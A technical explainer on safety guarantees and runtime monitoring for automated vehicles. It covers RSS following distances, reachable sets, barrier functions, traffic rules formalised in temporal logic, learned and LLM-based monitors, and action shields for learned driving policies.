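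Under their rule, the I-24 cars braked at 3 m/s² starting from a gap of 30 m. By the same formula, with both cars travelling at 30 m/s, they would have needed a gap of 94 m to be safe behind a car that can brake at 8 m/s², even if they reacted without delay.

If the rear car keeps the 43.2 m gap calculated for 8 m/s² but the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the front car stops in 20 m instead of 25 m, and the gap is 5 m too short. In the worst case, the rear car hits the front car at $\sqrt{2 \times 4 \times 5}$, or about 6 m/s, which is a much less serious crash than one at 20 m/s. The impact could be slower still, because $b_{\min}$ is the least braking the rear car must apply, and on a dry road it could brake harder.

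### The proper response and the proof

In RSS, a situation is *dangerous* as soon as the gap is no longer safe, which happens well before a crash. The rear car must then make a *proper response*. For the first $\rho$ seconds it may do anything except accelerate at more than $a$. After that it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it comes to a stop first, it must not start again while the situation is dangerous. The front car may brake at up to $b_{\max}$ throughout.

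Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds this way never hits the car ahead, provided that nobody reverses:

1. The rear car begins to move only when the gap is safe, so no collision has happened at the start.
2. While the gap stays safe, there is no collision, because the situation has to become dangerous before the cars can touch.
3. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for the proper response to work. No collision therefore happens before the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops.
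4. If the gap is safe again, step 2 applies. If the rear car has stopped, it waits for a safe gap, and then step 2 applies.

Step 3 depends on the formula, which compares only the positions where the two cars stop. Hasuo's introduction for logicians, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), shows why comparing these positions is enough. If the rear car is faster than the front car throughout, the gap shrinks until the rear car stops. If it starts slower and later becomes faster, the gap grows and then shrinks. If it is slower throughout, the gap only grows. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or when the rear car stops. This reasoning requires $b_{\min}$ to be smaller than $b_{\max}$. Otherwise the rear car could start faster and end slower, and the cars might touch in between.

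In traffic, the car calculates the limit that every other vehicle places on its acceleration and obeys the strictest. This works because these limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, a car between a tailgater and a braking lorry would have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### Sideways movement, priority and hidden traffic

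The lateral rule has the same form. Both cars accelerate towards each other for the response time, then brake sideways, and must end up at least a small distance $\mu$ apart. The rule includes $\mu$ because no car drives perfectly straight. If the response time is 0.5 s and the lateral acceleration and braking limits are both 1 m/s², two cars driving parallel need 0.5 m plus $\mu$ between them. If one of them is drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 1.1 m plus $\mu$.

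Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so a situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The proper response then applies to whichever distance became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthways, so if one drifts toward the other, it has to correct its sideways movement. A car that closes in from behind in the same lane has to brake.

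Where two routes cross, the distance is safe if the car without priority could accelerate for the whole response time and still stop before the crossing. With the parameters above, a car approaching at 10 m/s needs 21.9 m to do that. Even with priority, a driver at a green light must brake for a car stuck in the junction against a red light if there is enough room to stop. More generally, when another road user fails to respond properly, the car must swerve or brake if that would avoid a crash. In judging this, the car assumes that the other vehicle will carry on as it is, and it must not break its duties to anyone else.

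When a building hides part of a road, RSS lets a car assume a top speed for the hidden traffic, based on the place and on who has priority. The car can't assume that the hidden road is empty, and if it assumed that traffic could approach at any possible speed, it could never pull out. Suppose the car can see 60 m along a crossing road and needs three seconds to clear it. A hidden car travelling at 15 m/s would take at least four seconds to arrive, but one at 25 m/s could arrive in 2.4. The car may therefore pull out if engineers set the assumed top speed at 15 m/s, but not if they set it at 25 m/s.

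### Reachable sets and a verified stop

RSS has a separate rule for each kind of encounter. Reachability analysis replaces these with one general calculation. A reachable set contains all the positions a vehicle could occupy at a given time under assumed limits on its motion. Let $Y_0(t)$ be the area that the automated car could cover at time $t$, and $Y_i(t)$ the area that road user $i$ could cover. The condition in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) is that they never overlap:

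$$Y_0(t) \cap Y_i(t) = \emptyset \quad \text{for every } i .$$

The front car from the earlier example is 43.2 m ahead, travelling at 20 m/s, and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s². After one second, its rear bumper could be anywhere in a stretch 5.5 m long. The stretch grows with the square of the time, so after two seconds it is 22 m long. Its near end stops moving 68.2 m from the rear car's starting point. A rear car that carries out the RSS proper response stops at that same point, so in a single lane the two methods give the same safe distance.

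In two dimensions, the reachable sets soon fill the road. A car in the next lane that may accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² could move 4 m in two seconds, which is more than most lane widths. The planner therefore cannot verify a whole journey, so it verifies that the car can always stop. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the procedure, which is again inductive. The car starts with a *fail-safe trajectory*, a stopping manoeuvre that avoids every reachable set. At each planning step, it looks for a new trajectory that also leaves a verified stop available in the next step. If it can't find one, it carries out the stop it verified in the previous step.

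The choice of stopping manoeuvre affects how cautiously the car drives. From 20 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s² takes five. The gentler stop is more comfortable, but the planner has to predict other road users' movements for twice as long. The uncertainty about their positions grows fourfold, so more manoeuvres fail the check. The 2018 paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. It also discusses what counts as a safe final state, which is difficult to define on a motorway because a car standing still in a live lane is itself a hazard.

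Later systems keep this structure. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every component that proposes a manoeuvre must supply both its intended trajectory and a fail-safe one, and a verifier tests the fail-safe trajectory against the worst-case positions of all other road users. *SanDRA* (2025) applies reachable sets to a car whose manoeuvres come from a large language model. Its guarantee holds only if other road users behave as its traffic rules and motion models assume. Without some such restriction, the system would have to allow for an oncoming car swerving across the centre line at any moment, which would rule out driving on any two-way road.

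### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h(x)$ gives each state $x$ a score that is zero or positive inside the envelope and negative outside it. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, relate the idea to the older one of a control invariant set, which is a set of states that a suitable controller can keep the car inside forever. If the car moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control input, the input must satisfy

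$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \bigl( f(x) + g(x)\,u \bigr) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x)$$

for some positive constant $\alpha$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The inequality lets $h$ fall quickly while the car is far from the edge of the envelope, and stops it from falling at all once $h$ reaches zero. A car that starts inside therefore stays inside.

The hard part is finding a suitable $h$. The gap $d$ itself won't do, because its rate of change is $v_f - v_r$, which doesn't contain the acceleration. By the time the gap is nearly zero, no amount of braking can help. A function that works for car-following is

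$$h = d + \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} - \frac{v_r^2}{2b_{\min}} ,$$

the distance that would remain if both cars braked to a stop now. Assuming that the front car is always braking at $b_{\max}$, the inequality becomes a limit on the rear car's acceleration:

$$u \le b_{\min}\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v_r} - 1\right).$$

With both cars at 20 m/s, the same braking limits as before and $\alpha = 1$ per second, the rear car may hold its speed at a gap of 45 m. At 35 m it must brake at 2 m/s², and at 25 m it must brake at 4 m/s². The RSS response is more abrupt, since the car may accelerate until the gap falls below 43.2 m and must then brake at 4 m/s² or harder. The smoother response depends on $\alpha$, which the designer chooses. With $\alpha = 2$, the car may hold its speed down to a gap of 35 m.

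This version assumes no response time. Setting $\rho$ to zero in the RSS formula also gives 25 m, so the remaining 18.2 m of the RSS gap comes from the half-second delay. A barrier function for a real car also has to account for the delay and for the time between the software's checks of the inequality.

### What each method assumes and costs

| | Assumptions about others | Guarantee if they hold | Work while driving |
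|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | Limits on braking, sideways movement and hidden traffic, and proper responses from others | The car doesn't cause a crash, and no crashes happen if everyone complies | One set of formulas for each road user |
| Reachable sets | Limits on speed and acceleration, usually with some traffic rules | No collision before the car has stopped | Sets and overlap tests for each road user at each time step |
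| Barrier function | A model of everyone's motion with limits on how they can brake or steer | The car stays in the set where $h \ge 0$ | One inequality for each barrier |

With ten vehicles nearby, a reachability planner that checks five seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second must run 500 overlap tests for each trajectory. RSS needs ten distance checks. A barrier function needs about as little computation in the car as RSS, but engineers have to do much more work beforehand to find $h$ and show that the brakes can always satisfy the inequality. Reachable sets need more computation, but they handle unusual road layouts and combinations of vehicles without a new formula for each.

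All three methods suit a learned policy because the car can apply them to its current situation. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this with verifying the policy in advance. Engineers would have to check the policy in every possible traffic situation and repeat the work after every update to the network. An online check tests each proposed action, regardless of how the policy chose it. How the car replaces an action that fails is a separate design decision.

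### Machine-checked proofs

Hasuo warns that the published proofs for RSS rules are handwritten, and that human errors are easy to imagine in complicated driving scenarios. He suggests checking the proofs with interactive theorem provers, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from stated rules of logic. Strauss and Mitsch did this in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) for two cars in one lane, using KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

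The model lets both cars choose any acceleration within their limits when the gap is safe, and requires the proper response when it isn't. The proof covers every sequence of such choices over any number of control cycles, and all positive parameter values as long as $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$. The central step is to show that the rear car would always stop behind the front one if the rear car braked at $b_{\min}$ and the front car at $b_{\max}$. This is the same condition as $h \ge 0$ for the barrier function above.

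Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the RSS distance is the smallest safe distance. If the cars start even slightly closer, some permitted behavior leads to a crash. Engineers who want a shorter distance therefore have to change an assumption or allow a response other than braking. Both results also hold for two cars driving towards each other, where each must be able to stop in its share of the gap.

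The lateral rule is still unproved in this work. A car must stop before reversing, but it can switch from drifting left to drifting right without pausing, so the argument doesn't carry over directly. The model also leaves out tyre friction and measurement error. Strauss and Mitsch translate the verified controllers into Python and prove that the translation preserves safety, but the proof assumes that the computer's arithmetic is exact, when in fact it rounds.

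A runtime monitor generated from the model addresses part of the remaining gap. At each step, it checks whether the car either had a safe following distance and stayed within its acceleration limits, or was too close and braked. In one simulated test, the rear car had a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the collision that followed.

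### Choosing the parameters

The derivation does not determine the right parameter values. A larger $b_{\max}$ makes the guarantee hold in more situations but lengthens the gap. At the extreme, the rear car treats every moving vehicle as parked, which requires a gap of 68.2 m at 20 m/s. Critics can fairly object that the level of safety the proof gives therefore depends on judgement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the choice is a compromise and argue that regulators should make it, because the values define what every driver may expect of the others. They would allow different values for wet or icy roads, and a shorter response time and harder braking for automated cars.

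Harder braking sharply reduces the required gap, to 23.9 m in the table above, but the car must then be able to brake at 6 m/s² whenever it relies on that gap. If the road is wetter than the software estimates and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it could hit a stopped car at over 12 m/s. The vehicle behind must also be able to stop in time when the car brakes harder.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, standardises part of this choice by setting out which assumptions about other road users a safety model has to consider in common driving situations. These include how hard the car ahead might brake, how fast a neighbouring road user might move sideways and how long someone might take to respond. The standard doesn't prescribe the values or require RSS or any other particular model. Hasuo describes the work towards it as a notable example of efforts to advocate RSS. Two developers could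 both follow the standard and still keep quite different distances, so anyone comparing their cars needs to see the assumed values as well as the claim of compliance.

Another option is to calibrate the parameters on human driving. Hasuo takes his sample values from a 2020 study by Xu, Wang and Wu, who calibrated RSS for car-following on naturalistic driving data (recordings of people driving in ordinary traffic). He uses a response time of 0.3 s, a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking limits of 4 and 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, these values give a gap of 34.1 m, or 1.7 seconds. Strauss and Mitsch mention another study that examined the parameters and the resulting behavior on German motorways.

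Calibration can show whether a car will fit in with surrounding traffic, but it is weaker evidence of safety. Many people follow more closely than any cautious parameters would allow, and they usually avoid a crash because the car ahead rarely makes an emergency stop. To call a 1.5-second gap safe at 20 m/s, with the other parameters at their original values, engineers would have to assume that the rear car always brakes at 5.2 m/s² or harder. The most important parameter, $b_{\max}$, also depends on the hardest braking anyone does, which recordings of ordinary driving rarely capture.

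### Sensing errors and hidden obstacles

The formulas use true distances and speeds, but the car has only estimates. Suppose its sensors overstate the gap by 2 m and the front car's speed by 1 m/s. The software would accept a measured gap of 40.6 m when the true gap is 38.6 m and the car needs 43.2 m. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², in the worst case the car again hits it at about 6 m/s, even though every driver has behaved as assumed.

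Engineers can allow for measurement errors of a known size by assuming the shortest gap and the lowest front-car speed consistent with the measurement. Hasuo cites extensions of RSS that build this uncertainty into the rules. But no margin helps if the sensors miss the other car completely. Mobileye addresses this by having at least two independent sensing systems able to detect any object. This works only to the extent that the systems don't fail for the same reason, such as heavy rain.

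RSS has a different weakness when the front car hides an obstacle. If the front car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, the car behind has a gap of 43.2 m but needs up to 68.2 m to stop. In the worst case permitted by its parameters, it hits the stationary vehicle at 14 m/s. If it doesn't accelerate during the response time and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 35 m and avoids the crash. RSS permits the shorter gap because it lets the car assume that the driver ahead is also keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend this on practical grounds. Even with brakes capable of 10 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s would need a gap of about 45 m to rule out the danger, and motorway drivers often leave much less.

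### Overcautious driving

The opposite complaint is that worst-case envelopes make cars too cautious. Other drivers tend to move into a gap of 2.2 seconds, and the automated car then has to drop back to restore its distance. Reachable sets can be even more restrictive, because they include every movement the assumptions allow, however unlikely. Krasowski notes that at an urban junction, if the specification is loose, standing still may be the only action a system can verify.

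Because the RSS distance is already the smallest possible for a car that only brakes, researchers have explored other responses. Hasuo describes an extension by De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki that also allows swerving. At 20 m/s, a car that can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² needs about 28 m to move 2 m to one side, whereas stopping at 4 m/s² takes 50 m. Swerving is safe only if the space alongside is free, so it helps least in dense traffic, where overly cautious driving causes the most problems. Another extension, RSS+, adjusts the balance between safety and other goals before the car reaches the limit.

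### Blame and harm

A guarantee about who causes a crash is useful to courts and manufacturers, and Hasuo argues that unclear liability is holding back the deployment of automated cars. But a crash can harm people without anyone being responsible for it. In the example of the hidden stationary vehicle, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that there may be no one to blame, because the car behind made an assumption that RSS allows, and the driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't involved in the collision.

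Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, raise a related objection using a formal logic of obligations. An RSS car checks its own distance to every other vehicle but has no duty to prevent a crash between two others. For instance, it might cut suddenly across two lanes and startle one driver into hitting another. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalize this lack of duty as permission not to refrain from bringing about such a crash. In their logic, not refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so they conclude that RSS allows a car to facilitate crashes between other people.

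The conclusion depends on the formal definition of facilitating a crash. In the logic, a car brings about an event only if every possible outcome of its action includes that event. A sudden lane change makes a crash more likely but not certain, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Defenders can add that RSS forbids reckless cut-ins, and that no crashes would occur if every car responded properly to every other. A collision between two other cars therefore means that someone else broke a rule.

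On real roads, though, people often break these rules. A car that repeatedly brakes hard can trigger a rear-end collision two vehicles back without ever exceeding $b_{\max}$, and that collision would be missing from a safety record that counts only the crashes the car was responsible for.

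## Turning traffic rules into checks a computer can run

A car can keep every RSS distance and still break the law, for example by driving slowly past a school bus whose red lights are flashing. Developers therefore add runtime monitors for traffic rules. Legislators wrote those rules for people, who can judge what a "sufficient distance" is, but a monitor needs a formula it can evaluate many times a second.

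### From a sentence of law to a formula

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe a method for German law. They split each rule into a premise, which describes when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which describes what the driver must then do. They then look for exceptions elsewhere in the traffic code and add the opposite of each one to the premise. Every rule ends up in the form

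$$\Box\,(\text{premise} \Rightarrow \text{conclusion}),$$

where $\Box$ means "at all times".

The German ban on overtaking on the right needs several exceptions when written as a formal rule. The premise has to exclude exit lanes, acceleration lanes, dense traffic, and non-motorway roads in built-up areas. The conclusion forbids the car from being first behind another vehicle, then to its right, and then in front of it.

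The building blocks are *predicates*, statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "behind" and "to the right of". Temporal logic combines them using "and", "or" and "not", plus operators for time. Linear temporal logic can express the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, such as "within 10 seconds". Signal temporal logic also provides a *robustness value*, which is positive when the car obeys the rule and negative when it breaks it. The size of the value shows by how much.

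Esterle and colleagues convert each formula into a finite automaton so that a computer can run it. A finite automaton is a small program that moves between a few states as new data arrive. For the overtaking ban, the automaton must record whether the car was recently behind the other vehicle. If the car then passes on the right and pulls ahead, the automaton enters its violation state.

### The school-bus rule

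US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. Waymo's robotaxis have broken this rule on public roads. A monitor for the rule needs four predicates. Let $d$ be the distance to the bus in metres, which becomes negative once the car has reached the bus, and let $v$ be the car's speed in m/s.

| Predicate | Source | If wrongly false | If wrongly true |
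|---|---|---|---|
| $f$: the bus's red lights are flashing | Camera | The car doesn't stop, or sets off early | The car stops for no reason |
| $r$: the law applies to the car's side of the road | Map and local law | The car passes a bus it should stop for | The car stops where other drivers don't expect it |
| $k$: the car is at least 6 m from the bus ($d \ge 6$) | Camera, radar or laser scanner | The monitor ignores a bus the car could still stop for | The car stops too close |
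| $h$: the car is standing still ($v \le 0.1$) | Wheel sensors | A stationary car triggers an alarm | A creeping car passes the check |

Perception therefore supplies $f$ and $k$, and the car also relies on it to locate itself on the map for $r$. The rule becomes

$$\Box\Bigl[(f \wedge r \wedge k) \Rightarrow (k \;\mathsf{W}\; \neg f)\;\wedge\;\Diamond_{[0,10]}(h \;\mathsf{W}\; \neg f)\Bigr].$$

The expression $k \;\mathsf{W}\; \neg f$ means that $k$ must stay true until the lights are off, or indefinitely if they never go off. The symbol $\Diamond_{[0,10]}$ means "at some point in the next 10 seconds". The car must stay at least 6 m back until the lights go off. It must also come to a lasting stop within 10 seconds, unless the lights go off first.

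The position check would not work if it ended the car's duty to stay back when the premise became false, instead of when the lights went off. The premise includes $k$, so the car could make it false, and end that duty, by driving up to the bus.

To calculate the robustness value, the monitor gives each predicate a margin, which is $d - 6$ for $k$ and $0.1 - v$ for $h$. Yes-or-no predicates such as $f$ get plus or minus infinity. The margins combine as follows:

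$$\rho(\neg p) = -\rho(p), \quad \rho(p \wedge q) = \min(\rho(p), \rho(q)), \quad \rho(p \vee q) = \max(\rho(p), \rho(q)).$$

The value of "at all times" is the condition's smallest value over the period, and the value of "at some point" is its largest. An implication counts as "the premise is false or the conclusion is true".

Suppose the car is travelling at 12 m/s when the bus's lights come on 50 m ahead. It reacts after half a second, brakes at 3 m/s² and stops after 4.5 seconds, 20 m from the bus. The smallest margins are 14 m for position and 0.1 m/s for standing still, so the robustness value is the lower number, 0.1. The car obeys the rule if it waits until the lights go off after 25 seconds.

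If the policy pulls away after 18 seconds, accelerating at 1 m/s², the margin for standing still turns negative a tenth of a second later. The position margin stays positive for another 5.2 seconds, until the car is within 6 m of the bus. When the lights go off, the car is travelling at 7 m/s and is 4.5 m past the point where it reached the bus, so the margin for standing still is −6.9 and the position margin is −10.5. The robustness value for the whole stop is −10.5.

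This value combines margins measured in metres and in metres per second, so engineers normally scale them first. Speed can't fall below zero, so even a perfect stop never scores more than 0.1. The value therefore gives almost no warning before the car moves off, and scaling doesn't solve this problem.

A monitor can catch violations earlier by checking the car's plans. *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of monitor: those that use only what the car has already done, those that also use its next decision, and those that add forecasts of other road users. Forecasts give the most warning, but the verdict changes whenever the forecasts change. The paper chose the second kind, which in the school-bus example could reject the plan to pull away before the car moved.

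When the value turns negative, the monitor can record the violation, request another plan or alert a fallback controller. It can also change the commands directly. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a faulty cruise control that must stay more than 10 m behind another car. The enforcement software delays one acceleration command by 0.29 seconds, until the gap reaches 100 m. It later blocks another at a gap of 79 m, and 1.67 seconds after that it inserts its own command to slow down. In the school bus example, blocking the command to pull away would be enough, since the car is already stationary.

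### False readings

If the camera misses the flashing lights, $f$ is false and so is the premise. The formula then counts as satisfied with a robustness value of plus infinity, the best possible score, even if the car is driving past the bus at full speed.

Even a brief error can release a stopped car too early. Suppose the camera software processes ten images a second and mistakes flashing lights for dark ones in 1% of them, independently. If one dark image is enough to release the car, the chance of a false release during a 20-second stop is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87%. Requiring two seconds of dark images makes this kind of error negligible, but the car then waits two seconds longer at every bus. It also doesn't help if a passing lorry hides the lights for three seconds, so the monitor has to distinguish lights that are off from lights that aren't visible.

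*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that allows for noisy observations by estimating the probability of a violation within a set number of steps. Where the training data leave the system's behavior uncertain, the monitor uses a range of probabilities and assumes the worst value in it. It therefore misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. Its estimate is guaranteed only to be at least as cautious as an ideal monitor's, given the same observations, provided the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges.

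### Conflicts between rules

Suppose a cyclist swerves around a pothole and the car can no longer brake in time to stay behind. Drivers must leave 1.5 m when passing cyclists and must not cross the solid center line. If the car stays in its lane, it leaves the cyclist only 0.5 m.

| Plan | Distance from cyclist | Distance over the line | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.5 m | 0 m | −1.0 m |
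| Cross slightly | 1.0 m | 0.5 m | −0.5 m |
| Cross fully | 1.5 m | 1.0 m | −1.0 m |

A planner that maximizes the robustness value chooses the middle plan, which breaks both rules. Most people would prefer the car to cross the line completely and give the cyclist enough room.

A *rulebook*, which Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy introduced in 2019, solves this by ranking the rules. Each rule measures how badly a plan violates it, and a lower-ranked rule matters only when plans tie on the rules above it. Here the order might be collisions, then distance from cyclists, then lane markings. If the other lane is empty, no plan causes a collision, so the car crosses fully to keep its distance from the cyclist. If a car is coming the other way, the collision rule eliminates any plan that would hit it. The ranking can also be partial, with some pairs of rules left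 unranked, in which case several plans may be equally acceptable. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies a strict ranking to motion planning.

If the cyclist rule strictly outranks the line rule, an extra centimetre of space for the cyclist would justify going any distance over the line, unless space beyond a threshold such as 1.5 m no longer counts. Choosing the order also requires a moral and legal judgement that no formula can supply.

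Some apparent conflicts between rules are exceptions. In Britain, drivers may cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less if the road is clear, so the premise of the lane-marking rule should include this exception. Other conflicts come from the law itself. Esterle and colleagues found that German law gives priority to traffic on the main carriageway but also requires drivers to let others merge in turn where a lane ends. The code doesn't make merging in turn an exception to the priority rule, so correct translations of the two rules can contradict each other.

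### Testing the formulas on human drivers

Published formalisations cover only parts of the traffic code. Esterle and colleagues give formulas for six rules on dual carriageways, including safe distance, overtaking and merging in turn. They exclude pedestrians, cyclists, indicators, road signs and poor visibility, and leave lane choice and right of way for later work.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues take a broader approach to China's national traffic regulations. They find that 25 of the 49 articles in the relevant chapter concern driving behavior, and divide these into more than 90 clauses. They use five motorway articles and the rules for signalled junctions as worked examples. Each check has a trigger, so the monitor runs it only when the rule applies, and complex checks reuse simpler ones. For example, the overtaking check calls the lane-change check, which calls the check for driving on a lane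 line.

Esterle and colleagues also ran their formulas on recorded traffic at one merging site in Germany and another in China:

| Violation | German site | Chinese site |
|---|---|---|
| Not merging in turn (share of vehicles) | About 1% | More than 2% |
| Too close to the vehicle ahead (share of time) | About 8% | About 4% |
| Changing lanes too close to the vehicle behind (share of lane changes) | About 25% | About 25% |

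The violation rates depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Lane-change violations are close to zero as a share of total driving time, because the rule applies only at the moment of the change. The safe-distance figures assume a one-second reaction time and are much higher than those in an earlier study that left reaction time out. Both sites were merging areas with dense traffic, so the rates don't describe ordinary driving.

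Recorded driving helps find mistakes in the formulas. If nearly everyone breaks a rule, its formula is probably wrong, and Esterle and colleagues used the data to correct their predicates. As with calibrating RSS, though, fitting the predicates to human driving can build in bad habits. But if people violate a formula 8% of the time, a car that drives like them would trigger an alarm for almost five minutes in every hour.

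### How a monitor passes unsafe driving

To turn traffic rules into checks, researchers have to replace vague terms with numbers, and a poorly chosen number can let dangerous driving pass. German law allows passing on the right in dense traffic but doesn't define "dense". Esterle and colleagues set the threshold at eight or more vehicles within 20 m. The law also requires a "substantially higher" speed when overtaking, and they use a difference of 10 km/h, taken from a court ruling about trucks. The Chinese code bans driving on a lane line, which taken literally would ban lane changes, so Yu, Zhao and colleagues ban staying on the line for longer than a set time. If that limit were eight seconds, a car could straddle two lanes for seven seconds without triggering the check.

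A traffic rule that gives exact distances can still be unsafe at some speeds and too strict at others. On Chinese motorways, drivers must stay at least 100 m behind the car ahead when travelling above 100 km/h, and at least 50 m behind it below that speed. With the RSS parameters from the worked example, two cars travelling at 100 km/h need a gap of 73 m. The formula that Yu, Zhao and colleagues use applies the shorter distance at exactly 100 km/h, so a car following at 51 m passes the check. In a traffic jam the rule is far too strict, because it requires 50 m even at walking pace. Yu, Zhao and colleagues used motorway recordings that included congested sections, and they warn that this led to high violation rates for speed and distance.

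Local law affects the predicates as well as the thresholds. New York requires drivers to stop for a school bus on the opposite side of a divided highway, while California doesn't. Ohio requires drivers to stop at least 10 feet from the bus and Wisconsin at least 20 feet (6.1 m), so the 6 m in the formula above would be 10 cm too short in Wisconsin. A monitor that uses the wrong state's rules can fail to flag a violation even when it works as designed.

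A check also misses any danger that its predicates don't describe. The school-bus formula lets the car leave as soon as the lights go off, even if a child is still crossing. It also omits the amber lights that most US buses flash before the red ones. At 12 m/s, with a half-second response and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 15 m to stop, or 21 m including the required distance from the bus. If the red lights come on when the bus is closer than that, the car can't comply unless it has already slowed for the amber ones. Engineers can add predicates for children and amber lights, but they have to notice each omission first.

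### Monitors that learn to predict collisions

A learned monitor can look for patterns that nobody has written down. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a small neural network to predict whether a car would crash in the next three seconds. Its input is a quarter of a second of messages from the car's perception, prediction, planning and control software. They tested it on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The tests covered cut-ins on a motorway and crossing traffic at a junction without traffic lights.

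They compared it with time to collision and RSS, setting the alarm thresholds to aim for false alarms in 5% of safe frames. The table gives the share of frames in the last three seconds before a crash in which each monitor raised an alarm:

| Monitor | Motorway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 35% |
| RSS | 0% | 2% |
| Learned monitor | 49% | 65% |

The learned monitor gave at least one alarm in all 25 motorway runs that ended in a crash, with a median warning time of 4.2 seconds. At the junction, it gave an alarm in 98 of 99 such runs, with a median warning time of 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the time-to-collision measure. Each check takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

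The monitor's false alarms are a serious problem. At 20 frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate averages one false alarm a second. The reported precision implies that the monitor raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 crash-free motorway runs and 26 of the 33 crash-free junction runs. Requiring three alarms in a row reduces the motorway figure only to 39. The long motorway warning times are therefore less impressive than they look. In more than half of the motorway crashes, the first alarm came over three seconds ahead, when the study's labels still counted the situation as safe.

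Cheng and colleagues then used six hours of simulation to search for situations where the monitor made mistakes, and retrained it on them. This raised the detection rate per frame to 56% on the motorway and 75% at the junction. The results cover only two kinds of situation in one simulator. RSS also isn't meant to forecast every crash. A learned collision monitor can't replace the school-bus rule, either. A car that illegally passes the bus when no child is crossing doesn't crash, so a correct prediction would raise no alarm.

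### Checking a plan against its stated reason

Some newer driving models produce a planned trajectory along with a sentence explaining what they intend to do. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether a monitor could use that sentence as a rule that the trajectory must follow. They studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA that plans 6.4 seconds ahead, and labelled 150 of its explanations and trajectories by hand.

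A third of the explanations were unreliable, usually because they described something that wasn't there, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a trajectory that didn't carry out the manoeuvre described. Yu, Feng and Elbaum tested several automatic monitors on these 100 explanations and their trajectories. The best monitor used a large language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to compare each explanation with the trajectory's position relative to the lane. It detected 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. Without the lane information, it detected 18 and raised 15 false alarms, often because it misclassified following a bend as changing lanes. A simpler monitor that matched keywords to movements detected nine.

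The monitors check whether a trajectory matches its explanation, so they can miss unsafe trajectories and flag safe ones. Nine of the 100 trajectories were unsafe. The best monitor flagged seven of them, but it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones. The two unsafe trajectories it missed matched their explanations. In a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, it flagged seven. These tests used recorded plans and didn't measure how long before a crash the monitor would raise an alarm.

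Missing data and unclear wording also cause problems here. The monitors had no data on other road users, so they checked "keep distance" using the car's own speed, and some counted gentle acceleration as closing the gap. One monitor rejected a stop because the car was creeping at 0.02 to 0.06 m/s, which the 0.1 m/s tolerance in the school-bus formula would allow.

Speed is another obstacle. The driving model makes a new plan every tenth of a second, but the two text-generating judges that Yu, Feng and Elbaum timed took a median of 3.75 and 30.5 seconds to respond when given lane information. A model that only chooses a score took 0.1 seconds, but it raised 22 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs. Requiring two alarms in a row raised one monitor's precision from 58% to 88%, but cut the share of mismatches it detected from 88% to 60%.

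## Restricting the learner's actions

Safety envelopes and traffic rules determine which of the policy's possible actions are acceptable. The car needs a command at every step, so when the policy outputs an unacceptable action, the shield supplies an acceptable one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) groups published designs by whether they replace an unsafe action, project it onto the nearest safe one, or mask unsafe actions before the policy chooses.

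### Replacement, projection and masking

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m. With the RSS parameters used earlier, the required gap is 43.2 m, so the situation is dangerous. The half-second response time has passed, and the rear car must now brake at 4 m/s² or harder. If the car can accelerate at any rate from −8 to +3 m/s², the allowed range is −8 to −4 m/s², and the policy's output of +2 m/s² falls outside it.

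*Action replacement* discards the +2 and substitutes an unrelated safe action. The substitute can be a fixed response, such as full braking, or a random draw from the allowed range. A fixed response takes less computation because the shield can verify one action without computing the whole range.

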